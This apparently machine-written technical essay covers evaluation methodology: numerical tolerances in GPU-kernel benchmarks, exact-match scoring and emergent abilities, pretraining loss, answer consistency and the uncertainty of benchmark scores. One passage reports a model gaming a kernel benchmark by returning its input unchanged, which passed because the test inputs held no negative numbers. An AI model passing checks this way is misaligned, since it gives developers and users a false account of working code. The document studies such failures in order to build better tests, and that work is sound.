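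The simulation measured each program 16,384 times at each of 25 true values. The rates below come from formulas that matched the simulation to within half a percentage point. The fixed and hybrid rules are identical over this range.

| True value | False alarms, fixed or hybrid | Faults caught, fixed or hybrid | False alarms, relative | Faults caught, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0.1% | 96% | 99% |
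| 0.0003 | 0% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At small values, the relative rule catches nearly every fault only because it rejects nearly every result. The other two rules raise almost no false alarms, but they miss the fault when the value is as small as the noise. No limit would reliably separate faulty from fault-free results at that size, because the two overlap.

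The simulation favors the hybrid rule in one respect, because a wrong sign is an error of 200%, which any of the rules catches at large values. If the true value were 1 and the program were 4% off, the fixed rule would catch the error but the hybrid would miss it. A kernel test still needs the proportional part, because rounding errors in a kernel usually grow with the numbers, while the noise in the simulation stays constant. The hybrid's fixed part also works because You and colleagues calculated it from the noise. KernelBench's 0.01 has no such basis, and in the softmax problem it is thousands of times larger than the correct answer.

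### The limits KernelBench and its successors have used

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports that KernelBench originally set both parts of the tolerance to 0.01 and tested five random inputs. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to Huawei and Google chips and kept these settings so that models could gain speed by switching to a less precise format. The tolerance is therefore part of the task, because a kernel that calculates in bf16 when the reference uses fp32 counts as a valid optimization rather than a mistake.

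KernelBench now uses a tolerance of 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for the two shorter formats. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds large kernels out of smaller ones, adopted the fp32 tolerance. It also switched off a GPU mode that multiplies fp32 matrices faster but less precisely, because that mode affected which kernels passed. For one task in very low precision, it followed another benchmark's rule, which sets atol to 0.1 and rtol to 0.2 and requires only 85% of the numbers to pass.

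*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) loosened the fp32 limit again, to 0.001, and justified it with a calculation. The paper estimates the error of a sum of a million terms as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. After several such sums in a row, with other functions in between, the error could reach 6 × 10⁻⁴. An error of that size would make a limit of 0.0001 reject correct kernels, but would still pass at 0.001.

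The estimate is probably too high. The paper gives machine precision as 2⁻²⁴ but uses the value of 2⁻²³, which doubles the result. The √n rule also assumes that numbers are added one at a time to a running total, whereas GPU kernels often add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. With a million numbers, each passes through only about 20 additions this way, so the error is much smaller. The estimate is also a proportion of the sum of absolute values, so it can't be compared with atol without knowing that sum.

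### How a stricter limit changed the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also scored seven models under both limits, which is more informative than the estimate. The table covers the 100 single-operation problems. Speed is measured relative to PyTorch, so 0.5 means half as fast, and is the geometric mean over the problems a model solved.

| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Speed at 0.001 | Speed at 0.0001 |
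|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The order changes a great deal between the two limits. Ranked by problems solved, Claude Opus 4.7 falls from fourth place to last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from sixth to a tie for first. GPT-5.5's kernels are slower than PyTorch under one limit and faster under the other, even though they come from the same set of attempts.

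Zhang and colleagues explain the speeds by selection. The stricter limit removes whole types of problem, such as softmax and other operations that need long sums, and the models' kernels tend to be slow on these. If GPT-5.5's kernels for the other 83 problems stayed the same, its kernels for the 16 problems it lost must have run at about a sixth of PyTorch's speed on average. Evaluators could avoid this selection effect by comparing speeds only on problems that a model solves under both limits. They could also count every failed problem as a speed of 1, since a user can always go back to PyTorch.

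It is less clear that the kernels lost under the stricter limit were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none, on these problems or the harder ones. It may fail the sensitive problems under either limit, or it may write kernels that compute sums more accurately, in which case the stricter limit measures a real difference in quality. Comparing the lost kernels with a more precise reference would show whether they were correct.

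### When no single limit works

The error of a correct kernel depends heavily on its inputs. Yoo and colleagues multiplied 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in fp32. With inputs of typical magnitude 0.01, the largest error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With inputs a thousand times larger, it was about 0.02, a million times as much. No fixed tolerance could suit both cases, but one proportional to the typical size of the output would have, because the products also grew by a factor of a million.

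They then planted bugs in two building blocks of a language model, both in bf16, and ran each version 20 times. The first block was attention, which calculates how much each word should draw on earlier ones. A fixed tolerance of 0.001 rejected the correct version every time. At 0.01 the correct version always passed, but so did two of the five buggy versions. In the second block, the feed-forward block, 0.01 rejected every correct output. Of the three tolerances they tried, only 0.1 was usable for this block, but two of the six buggy versions always passed at that tolerance and another passed in 15 of 20 runs.

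Trying more limits between 0.001 and 0.01 would not have fixed the attention test, because for both missed bugs, the smallest error of the faulty version was below the largest error of the correct one. Any limit that accepts all correct outputs will therefore sometimes accept the bug. Yoo and colleagues caught bugs more often by checking the result of each step inside the block, with each step's limit set at the largest error seen in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. In the feed-forward block, this caught the bugs in 100 of 120 runs, up from 65. In attention, it caught one of the two missed bugs in 12 of 20 runs but still never caught the other.

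### The drift towards looser limits

Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances. A program flagged 125 changes as loosenings and 70 as tightenings, including 13 flagged as both. Shi checked a sample of 40 from each group and found 35 real loosenings and 25 real tightenings. Applying those rates to all the flagged changes gives about 2.5 real loosenings for each real tightening. The samples are small, so the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 3.

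Some of these changes were probably right, for example when a library adopted a less precise format. But developers have more reason to loosen limits than to tighten them, because a limit that is too tight makes a test fail, and someone has to deal with that before work can continue. A limit that is too loose causes no such interruption. In the library vLLM, a test with atol and rtol both set to 0.5 missed a memory error that corrupted outputs. With those settings, an output of zero passes whenever the correct value is between −1 and 1. Another library, Liger-Kernel, has a test with an atol of 10,000.

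Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, says typical tolerances are one to three orders of magnitude larger than the errors kernels actually make. That figure comes from the paper's introduction, not its experiment, which tested 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted bugs. Sarkar's checker varied the input sizes, used a high-precision reference, and set a separate tolerance for each operation and format. It caught all nine bugs and accepted all the correct kernels, while a conventional check on one input size passed all 24 kernels.

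Some of those conventional passes are hard to reconcile with the tolerances benchmarks publish. One planted bug leaves out a factor of one half, so the kernel returns twice the correct value. With the absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.01, this bug passes only if every correct value is smaller than about 0.0101 in magnitude. The experiment is better evidence for testing several input sizes, because one softmax bug failed none of 10 tests on regular sizes but 6 of 10 on awkward ones.

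Tolerances can also be too tight. PyTorch's defaults rejected 24% of the correct Liger-Kernel runs in Shi's study, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the precise value was 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but the bf16 reference was 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. Calculating the reference in a more precise format is a better remedy than loosening the tolerance, which a developer may well do when such a test fails.

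### How to derive a tolerance

One can calculate a tolerance from the number format, the length of the longest sum, the size of the values and a safety factor. Shah and Shrestha use 4 × ε × √N × scale for sums, where ε is the machine precision, N the number of terms and scale the size of the values. For a million fp32 terms of size 1, the tolerance is 0.0002 or 0.0005, depending on the definition of machine precision.

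Developers at the chip maker AMD proposed a fuller formula, which Shi describes. It was meant to replace a hand-picked atol of 100:

rtol = f × max(u_c, u_o, K × u_a)

atol = f × M × max(u_c, 2u_o, K × u_a)

Here u_c, u_o and u_a are the machine precisions of the calculation, the output and the running total. K is the number of terms in the sum, f is the safety factor, and M is the largest reference value, rounded down to a power of two.

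Suppose the softmax problem uses bf16 with running totals in fp32, with f = 2. K is 393,216, so K × u_a is 0.023, which is larger than the bf16 precision of 0.004. That makes rtol 0.047. The largest reference value is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so atol is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. For a typical probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the total allowance is 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 12% of the value, compared with 400,000% under the 0.01 rule. Both the zeros and the kernel that cut up the rows would fail. The formula multiplies by K because it assumes the worst case, and using √K instead would shrink the allowance to about 3%.

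Shi's program, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for every number in the output. The tester writes a reference version of the kernel and marks where it rounds and to which format. The program runs this version in high precision on the actual test input and tracks how large the rounding error could be after each operation. The safety factor follows from the rate of false alarms the tester will accept. For a kernel with a million outputs and one false alarm in a million runs, the factor is about 7.7.

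In tests of 13 operations on two GPUs, numoracle rejected none of the 33,960 correct runs on each GPU. On one of the GPUs, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried 400 tuned combinations of atol and rtol on part of the material. Among the combinations that kept false alarms to 1% or less for every kind of input, the best caught 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50.

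Any such calculation has to account for correlated errors, like those of the ten resistors calibrated against one standard. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a number with a small rounding error and adding the results. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by 8. If the tolerance were calculated as though the errors were independent, it would be 1.42, and a correct kernel would fail.

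### Whether the inputs matter more than the limit

No tolerance can catch incorrect code that gives the right output on every test input. GPT-5.5 solved a KernelBench problem by returning the input unchanged. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the benchmark's inputs contained no negative numbers, so the error was exactly zero. The reported speedup was 374x. Zhang and colleagues caught the problem by reversing the sign of the inputs.

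Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that multiplied the rows of a table by factors meant for its columns. This mistake barely changed the result, because that was an average over a billion random entries. On the standard inputs, the correct and incorrect averages typically differ by about 0.00001, so the kernel would have passed even the stricter limit of 0.0001. It also passed on all four sets of inputs that Zhang and colleagues used.

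Shah and Shrestha argue that this is the main problem, and that tightening tolerances does little about it. They ran stricter checks on 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had recorded as working. Several of these checks need no tolerance. One places infinities and NaNs (the code for an undefined result) in the input and checks that they appear in the right places in the output. Another runs the kernel five times and requires identical results. Of the kernels, 39.5% failed at least one check that needs no tolerance or did not run at all, and 62.1% failed at least one check of any kind.

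Most of the 39.5% comes from the check for NaNs and infinities, without which the figure falls to 8.7%. The check is worth including because a NaN is often a sign that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides that sign from the developer. But someone whose data never contain NaNs will not notice the fault. Removing the check lowers the 62.1% less, to 42.9%.

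People can also disagree about what counts as a correct kernel. Shah and Shrestha mark a kernel down if it works for only one input size. Zhang and colleagues consider fixing the input size a legitimate way to gain speed, and describe a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because its input size was fixed in advance.

The best support for Shah and Shrestha's view comes from rerunning KernelBench's own test on the same kernels. With a limit of 0.01, the test accepted 1,487 kernels that their checks rejected. Tightening the limit to 0.0001 for fp32 reduced that number by only 15%, to 1,263. They also summarise a companion study in which Sarkar set limits from the measured errors of correct kernels. These limits raised the share of faulty runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4% and rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs.

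However, the kernels in their collection had already passed some check. That check had probably removed many kernels with errors large enough to exceed an ordinary tolerance, which makes the tolerance look less important than it is. Shi's planted faults had not been filtered this way, and a better tolerance caught at least 33 more of the 124. But Shi chose those faults, and some are subtle rounding mistakes that may be rare in practice. Neither collection shows how often each kind of fault occurs in unfiltered AI-written kernels.

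The choice of inputs also affects which bugs a tolerance can catch. In one of the attention bugs that Yoo and colleagues missed, the kernel skips a step that keeps exponentials from overflowing. On ordinary inputs its result is almost exactly right, which would explain why no limit could separate it from a correct kernel. With large enough scores, it would return infinities or NaNs and fail any tolerance. An evaluator who has a choice should probably first add negative, very large and oddly sized inputs, then derive a limit for each kind. The added inputs take only a few more runs.

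## All-or-nothing scoring, emergent abilities and consistency

KernelBench accepts an AI-written kernel only if every number in its output is within the tolerance. Many other benchmarks allow no error. Under exact match, a common rule for arithmetic and short factual answers, a program compares the model's answer with the key character by character, so an answer with nine of its ten digits right gets no credit.

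Exact-match scoring leaves little room for graders to disagree, but scores can stay near zero while models steadily improve, then rise sharply within one or two model generations. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many of the sudden gains in AI abilities result from this kind of scoring.

### How steady progress turns into a jump

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of a correct answer is p^L. With ten steps, a model with p = 0.90 solves 35% of the tasks and a model with p = 0.99 solves 90%.

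The slope of this curve is L × p^(L − 1). With ten steps, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is near 50%, but almost 10 points when p is near 100%.

Researchers usually plot scores against model size. In the invented example below, the loss per step, −ln p, halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The score for ten steps is e^(−10 × loss).

| Relative model size | Loss per step | One step right | All ten steps right |
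|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would very probably score zero and the third would get about two right. Anyone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appears suddenly at size 1,000, although the loss falls at the same rate throughout.

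Real steps are rarely independent. A model might get 90% of steps right because it solves nine problems in ten and gets every step of the tenth wrong. It would then score 90%, not the 35% that p^L gives for ten steps. Whenever p varies between questions, the average of p^L is higher than the average p raised to the power L, so the simple formula underestimates the score. If steps differ in difficulty, the score is the product of their separate probabilities, and one hard step can keep it near zero.

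### The mirage argument

Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they call an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Multi-step reasoning is one example.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. They first had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped sharply with model size. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) would have to change to correct each answer, the scores improved gradually with size. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to do better than chance.

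They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two of those five, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent. They are also two of the most common metrics in BIG-Bench, so part of that share is to be expected.

The paper's last test was designed to produce sudden jumps. It used a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and the network's average error fell smoothly as it grew. When an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed limit, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. A badly placed tolerance can therefore produce the same kind of jump as having no tolerance.

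The p^L formula does not directly explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have only one answer to get right. These jumps occur because the score depends only on the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the others 35%, 20% and 15%. If a slightly better model gives the right option 35% and the first wrong option 30%, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score adds up (y − ŷ)² over the options, where ŷ is the model's probability for an option and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It improves only from 0.675 to 0.575, where 0 is perfect. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps they examined disappeared.

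### Jumps that survive smoother measures

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, throughout training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. All three started to improve only once the pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss do not.

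This is good evidence that the scoring rule does not cause every threshold. But several small abilities may still have improved smoothly, with a threshold only in their combination. To favour the right option in a physics question, for example, a model may need to recall a formula, apply it and convert a unit. If one failure ruins the result, the chance that all L steps succeed is already p^L before the model gives any probabilities, so no measure of its output can recover the smooth improvement in each step.

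The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually with model size, even though no single model has half the ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on internal measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

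Another reply is that users often need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. For these users the ability does appear suddenly, even if the probability of getting each digit right rises gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument was about predictability rather than whether strict metrics should be used, and someone who knows the probability p of getting each token right and the answer's length L can predict the jump.

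### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and each generation of models halves the failure rate per step, so that the success rate per step rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. The success rate for the whole attack then rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 60%. A developer who tests the first model on 50 complete attacks has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, and could easily conclude that the danger is far away. Testing each step separately would show that the model already succeeds at each step 60% of the time.

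An average over steps can also mislead. If a model has a 99% chance of success at each of nine steps and a 1% chance at the tenth, its average is 89%, and the formula predicts that 32% of attacks succeed, when the true figure is 0.9%. A single advance on the tenth step could raise the attack success rate to about 90%, and evaluators could not have predicted this from trends in the other nine. They should therefore report the success rate for each step and focus on the lowest. They also need to consider retries, since some attackers need only one success in k attempts.

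### Smooth measures need choices too

A smooth measure gives partial credit, so whoever chooses the measure has to decide what earns that credit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, trained models of several sizes to add and multiply. Exact match on multiplication was so low that it was uninformative, so they used two other measures. One is |log(o/g)|, where o is the model's output and g is the correct answer. They call this relative error, but it is the logarithmic error. The other, edit similarity, is based on how many digits one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output. The table applies these measures to three wrong answers to 63 × 64, which is 4,032.

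| Answer | Exact match | Edit similarity | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,033 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0002 |
| 9,032 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 403 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.30 |

Edit similarity scores the three mistakes equally because each is one digit away from the answer. Logarithmic error penalizes the last about 9,000 times as heavily as the first. Zhou and colleagues point out that logarithmic error gives most weight to the leading digits and to the length of the number. This weighting suits a cost estimate but not an account number, where every wrong digit is equally bad.

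Pretraining loss involves similar choices. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss (2 and 4 in these cases), so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

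*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes limits under which each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

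### What accelerated sevenfold

The evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until then and about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The 7.1-fold acceleration therefore refers to absolute loss, not to loss as a proportion of its size or to loss above a floor. Because the loss is a logarithm, a fixed fall in loss is a fixed percentage fall in perplexity, and the two slopes correspond to perplexity falling by 2.2% and 14.4% a year.

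The loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum", and no model can predict with certainty which. Researchers often write the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Larger models and more data shrink the last two terms but not E, the floor. One could therefore argue for measuring progress by the proportional fall in the part of the loss above E.

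The table shows how much this matters, using invented loss values. The loss starts at 0.50, then falls for three years at METR's first rate and for nine months at its second. The last column compares yearly rates, which are compounded for the two proportional measures.

| Measure | Fall in the first three years | Fall in the next nine months | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 0.066 | 0.117 | 7.1 times |
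| Loss relative to its own size | 13% | 27% | 8.9 times |
| Loss above a floor of 0.20 | 22% | 50% | 11 times |

With a floor of 0.30, the acceleration would be about 21 times. All the measures give a factor of 7.1 at the break, but the proportional ones give more weight to later drops in loss because less loss remains. Absolute loss is probably the best headline measure because it doesn't require guessing a floor.

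The factor of seven is also sensitive to small changes in the early slope, because it divides by that slope. If the early slope had been 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would be four. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) suggests that the early slope was so low because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the improvements it had accumulated then arrived together. If that is right, part of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up, and extending the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake. Quoting both slopes next to the ratio would help readers judge this for themselves.

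### What pretraining loss leaves out

The loss also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer merges two tokens into one, the probability of the merged token is the product of the two old probabilities. The loss per token for that text then doubles, although the model predicts it equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

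A larger limitation of pretraining loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss that scored 127 and 149 on an index combining many benchmarks.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap in 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at equal perplexity was 52% as fast. This ratio is valid even though the index has no true zero, because rates of change don't depend on where zero is set. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity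 could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. That is uncertain, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

A smooth loss curve also does not show when an ability will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would come at which level of loss. Du and colleagues also found their thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval after the fact. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares log-loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. To set a safety limit, a company would need to measure directly how dangerous abilities change across several levels of loss.

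### Being right every time

Exact match requires every part of an answer to be right. Evaluators can also require a model to answer a question correctly on every try. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its tries are independent, its chance of getting a question right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Requiring five correct answers therefore raises its failure rate from 3% to 14%.

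The tries are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a picture once will probably misread it again. Requiring five right answers therefore usually lowers the score by less than this calculation predicts.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often models stay right when a question is reworded. They had a language model rephrase questions from six benchmarks and kept the versions that two other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. More than twenty models then answered each question, usually in seven to ten versions. A question's accessibility for a model is the share of versions the model gets right, and the question is reliable if the model gets them all right.

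They found 164 pairs of models whose ordinary accuracy on a benchmark differed by at most 3 points. In 40 of these pairs, the more accurate model was reliable on fewer questions. The difference was statistically significant in 16 pairs, whereas noise alone would produce about four. Accuracy ranks models in roughly the right order when they are far apart, but it is a poor guide to reliability when they are close, and buyers often have to choose between close competitors.

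### How equal averages hide different models

In a hypothetical example, model A gets every version of 60% of the questions right and every version of the other 40% wrong. Model B gets 60% of the versions of each question right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five versions right | 60% | 99% |
| All five versions right | 60% | 8% |

If a is the accessibility of a question, the chance of getting five random versions right is a⁵. Model A still averages 60%, because its accessibilities are all 0 or 1 and the fifth power leaves those unchanged. Model B has an accessibility of 0.6 on every question, so its average falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Model B is better for someone who can check answers and ask again, and model A is better for someone who has to trust every answer.

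Real differences are smaller but can still be substantial. On MMLU, the average scores of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B got all five versions of a question right 10.0 points more often and at least one version right 9.3 points less often.

Faghih and colleagues also report that about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages change order between these two tests. This is partly arithmetic, because with two versions instead of five, the two scores add up to twice the average. If two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one test therefore means an equal deficit on the other. Only 11 pairs had gaps of more than 2 points in both directions, and eight had significant gaps in both directions.

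Measuring consistency requires choosing what to repeat and how often. Asking the same question again is easier than rewording it, but makes the model look more consistent. When Qwen-3 8B was tested on TruthfulQA, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of comparisons between repeated answers to a question, and in 17.2% of comparisons between different wordings. The number of repetitions matters as much. If a model gets nine of ten versions of a question right, and passing requires getting every tested version right, it has a 50% chance of passing on five versions drawn at random and no chance on all ten. A consistency score is therefore as hard to interpret without the number of tries as an accuracy score is without its tolerance.

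### Consistency in agents

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, raise the same problem. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs of each task. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent knows when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm the failures do). Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

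One agent may always fail on the same tasks, while another with equal accuracy fails on different tasks each time. A company can give the first agent's problem tasks to people, but it can't do that with the second because it can't predict which tasks will fail. Consistency has to be reported with accuracy, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent.

Mistakes in the answer key distort some of these measures more than they distort accuracy. If an agent is confident and right but the key is wrong, the evaluator records overconfidence as well as a failure. When the Princeton team used only tasks with verified grading, predictability improved for almost every agent.

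How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person reviews each result but not when the agent works alone. Measuring consistency need not take much compute. On most of their benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues could estimate average accessibility about as precisely as ordinary accuracy by asking half the questions in two wordings each, which means asking no more questions in total than in one normal run.

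## The uncertainty of a benchmark score in NIST's study of 22 models

A model's consistency also affects how precisely a benchmark can measure its average accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues address this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They analysed the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has exam questions in many languages.

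### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

Suppose a model gets 178 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right, or about 90%. The simple standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 86% to 94%.

This is an interval for what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy, the share of questions the model would get right in the wider population of similar questions. It accounts for the chance selection of the benchmark's 198 questions. Benchmark accuracy is the average share the model gets right on those 198 questions alone. Its uncertainty arises only because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

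The variance of a score splits into two corresponding parts, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and W the average variance between repeated answers to one question. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard errors are

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n)

benchmark accuracy: √(W / (K × n))

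Suppose the model always gets 158 of the questions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Then B is 0.040 and W is 0.051, and the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.1 points | ± 4.2 points |
| 10 | ± 1.0 | ± 3.0 |
| 100 | ± 0.3 | ± 2.8 |

More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain by almost 3 points unless the evaluator adds questions. If a model always got the same 178 questions right and the same 20 wrong, its benchmark accuracy would have no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy would be uncertain by 4.2 points regardless of the number of runs. A single run can't distinguish this model from one whose answers vary between runs, so an interval for benchmark accuracy requires asking each question at least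 twice.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows the same pattern in the real GPQA-Diamond results. The simple formula's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on these 198 questions but not on questions of this kind in general. Benchmark accuracy suits a company whose product must answer a fixed list of questions. Most readers of a GPQA-Diamond score don't care about its particular questions, so they need generalized accuracy.

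The formula for generalized accuracy treats the benchmark as a random draw from a wider population of questions, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This assumption is hard to check. In practice, people write questions and then select them, often for difficulty. If that selection makes them unlike the questions the reader has in mind, the interval cannot account for the difference.

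Groups of related questions also make the simple standard error too small. The benchmark MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model on MGSM was 1.88 times the simple one, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

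Evaluators sometimes try to remove the variation between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Miller advises against this because it increases the variation between questions. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 60% chance of the right answer would always be right, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. If the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, B, the variance between questions, would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. The score can also shift. If the chances were spread evenly from a third to 100%, average accuracy would rise from 67% to 75% without any improvement in the model.

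### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose a second model gets 170 of the same 198 questions right, so the first leads by 4.0 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.5²), or 3.3 points, and an interval from −2.4 to 10.5. The interval includes zero, so these scores don't establish which model is better.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose they agreed on most of them:

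| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 167 | 11 |
| First model wrong | 3 | 17 |

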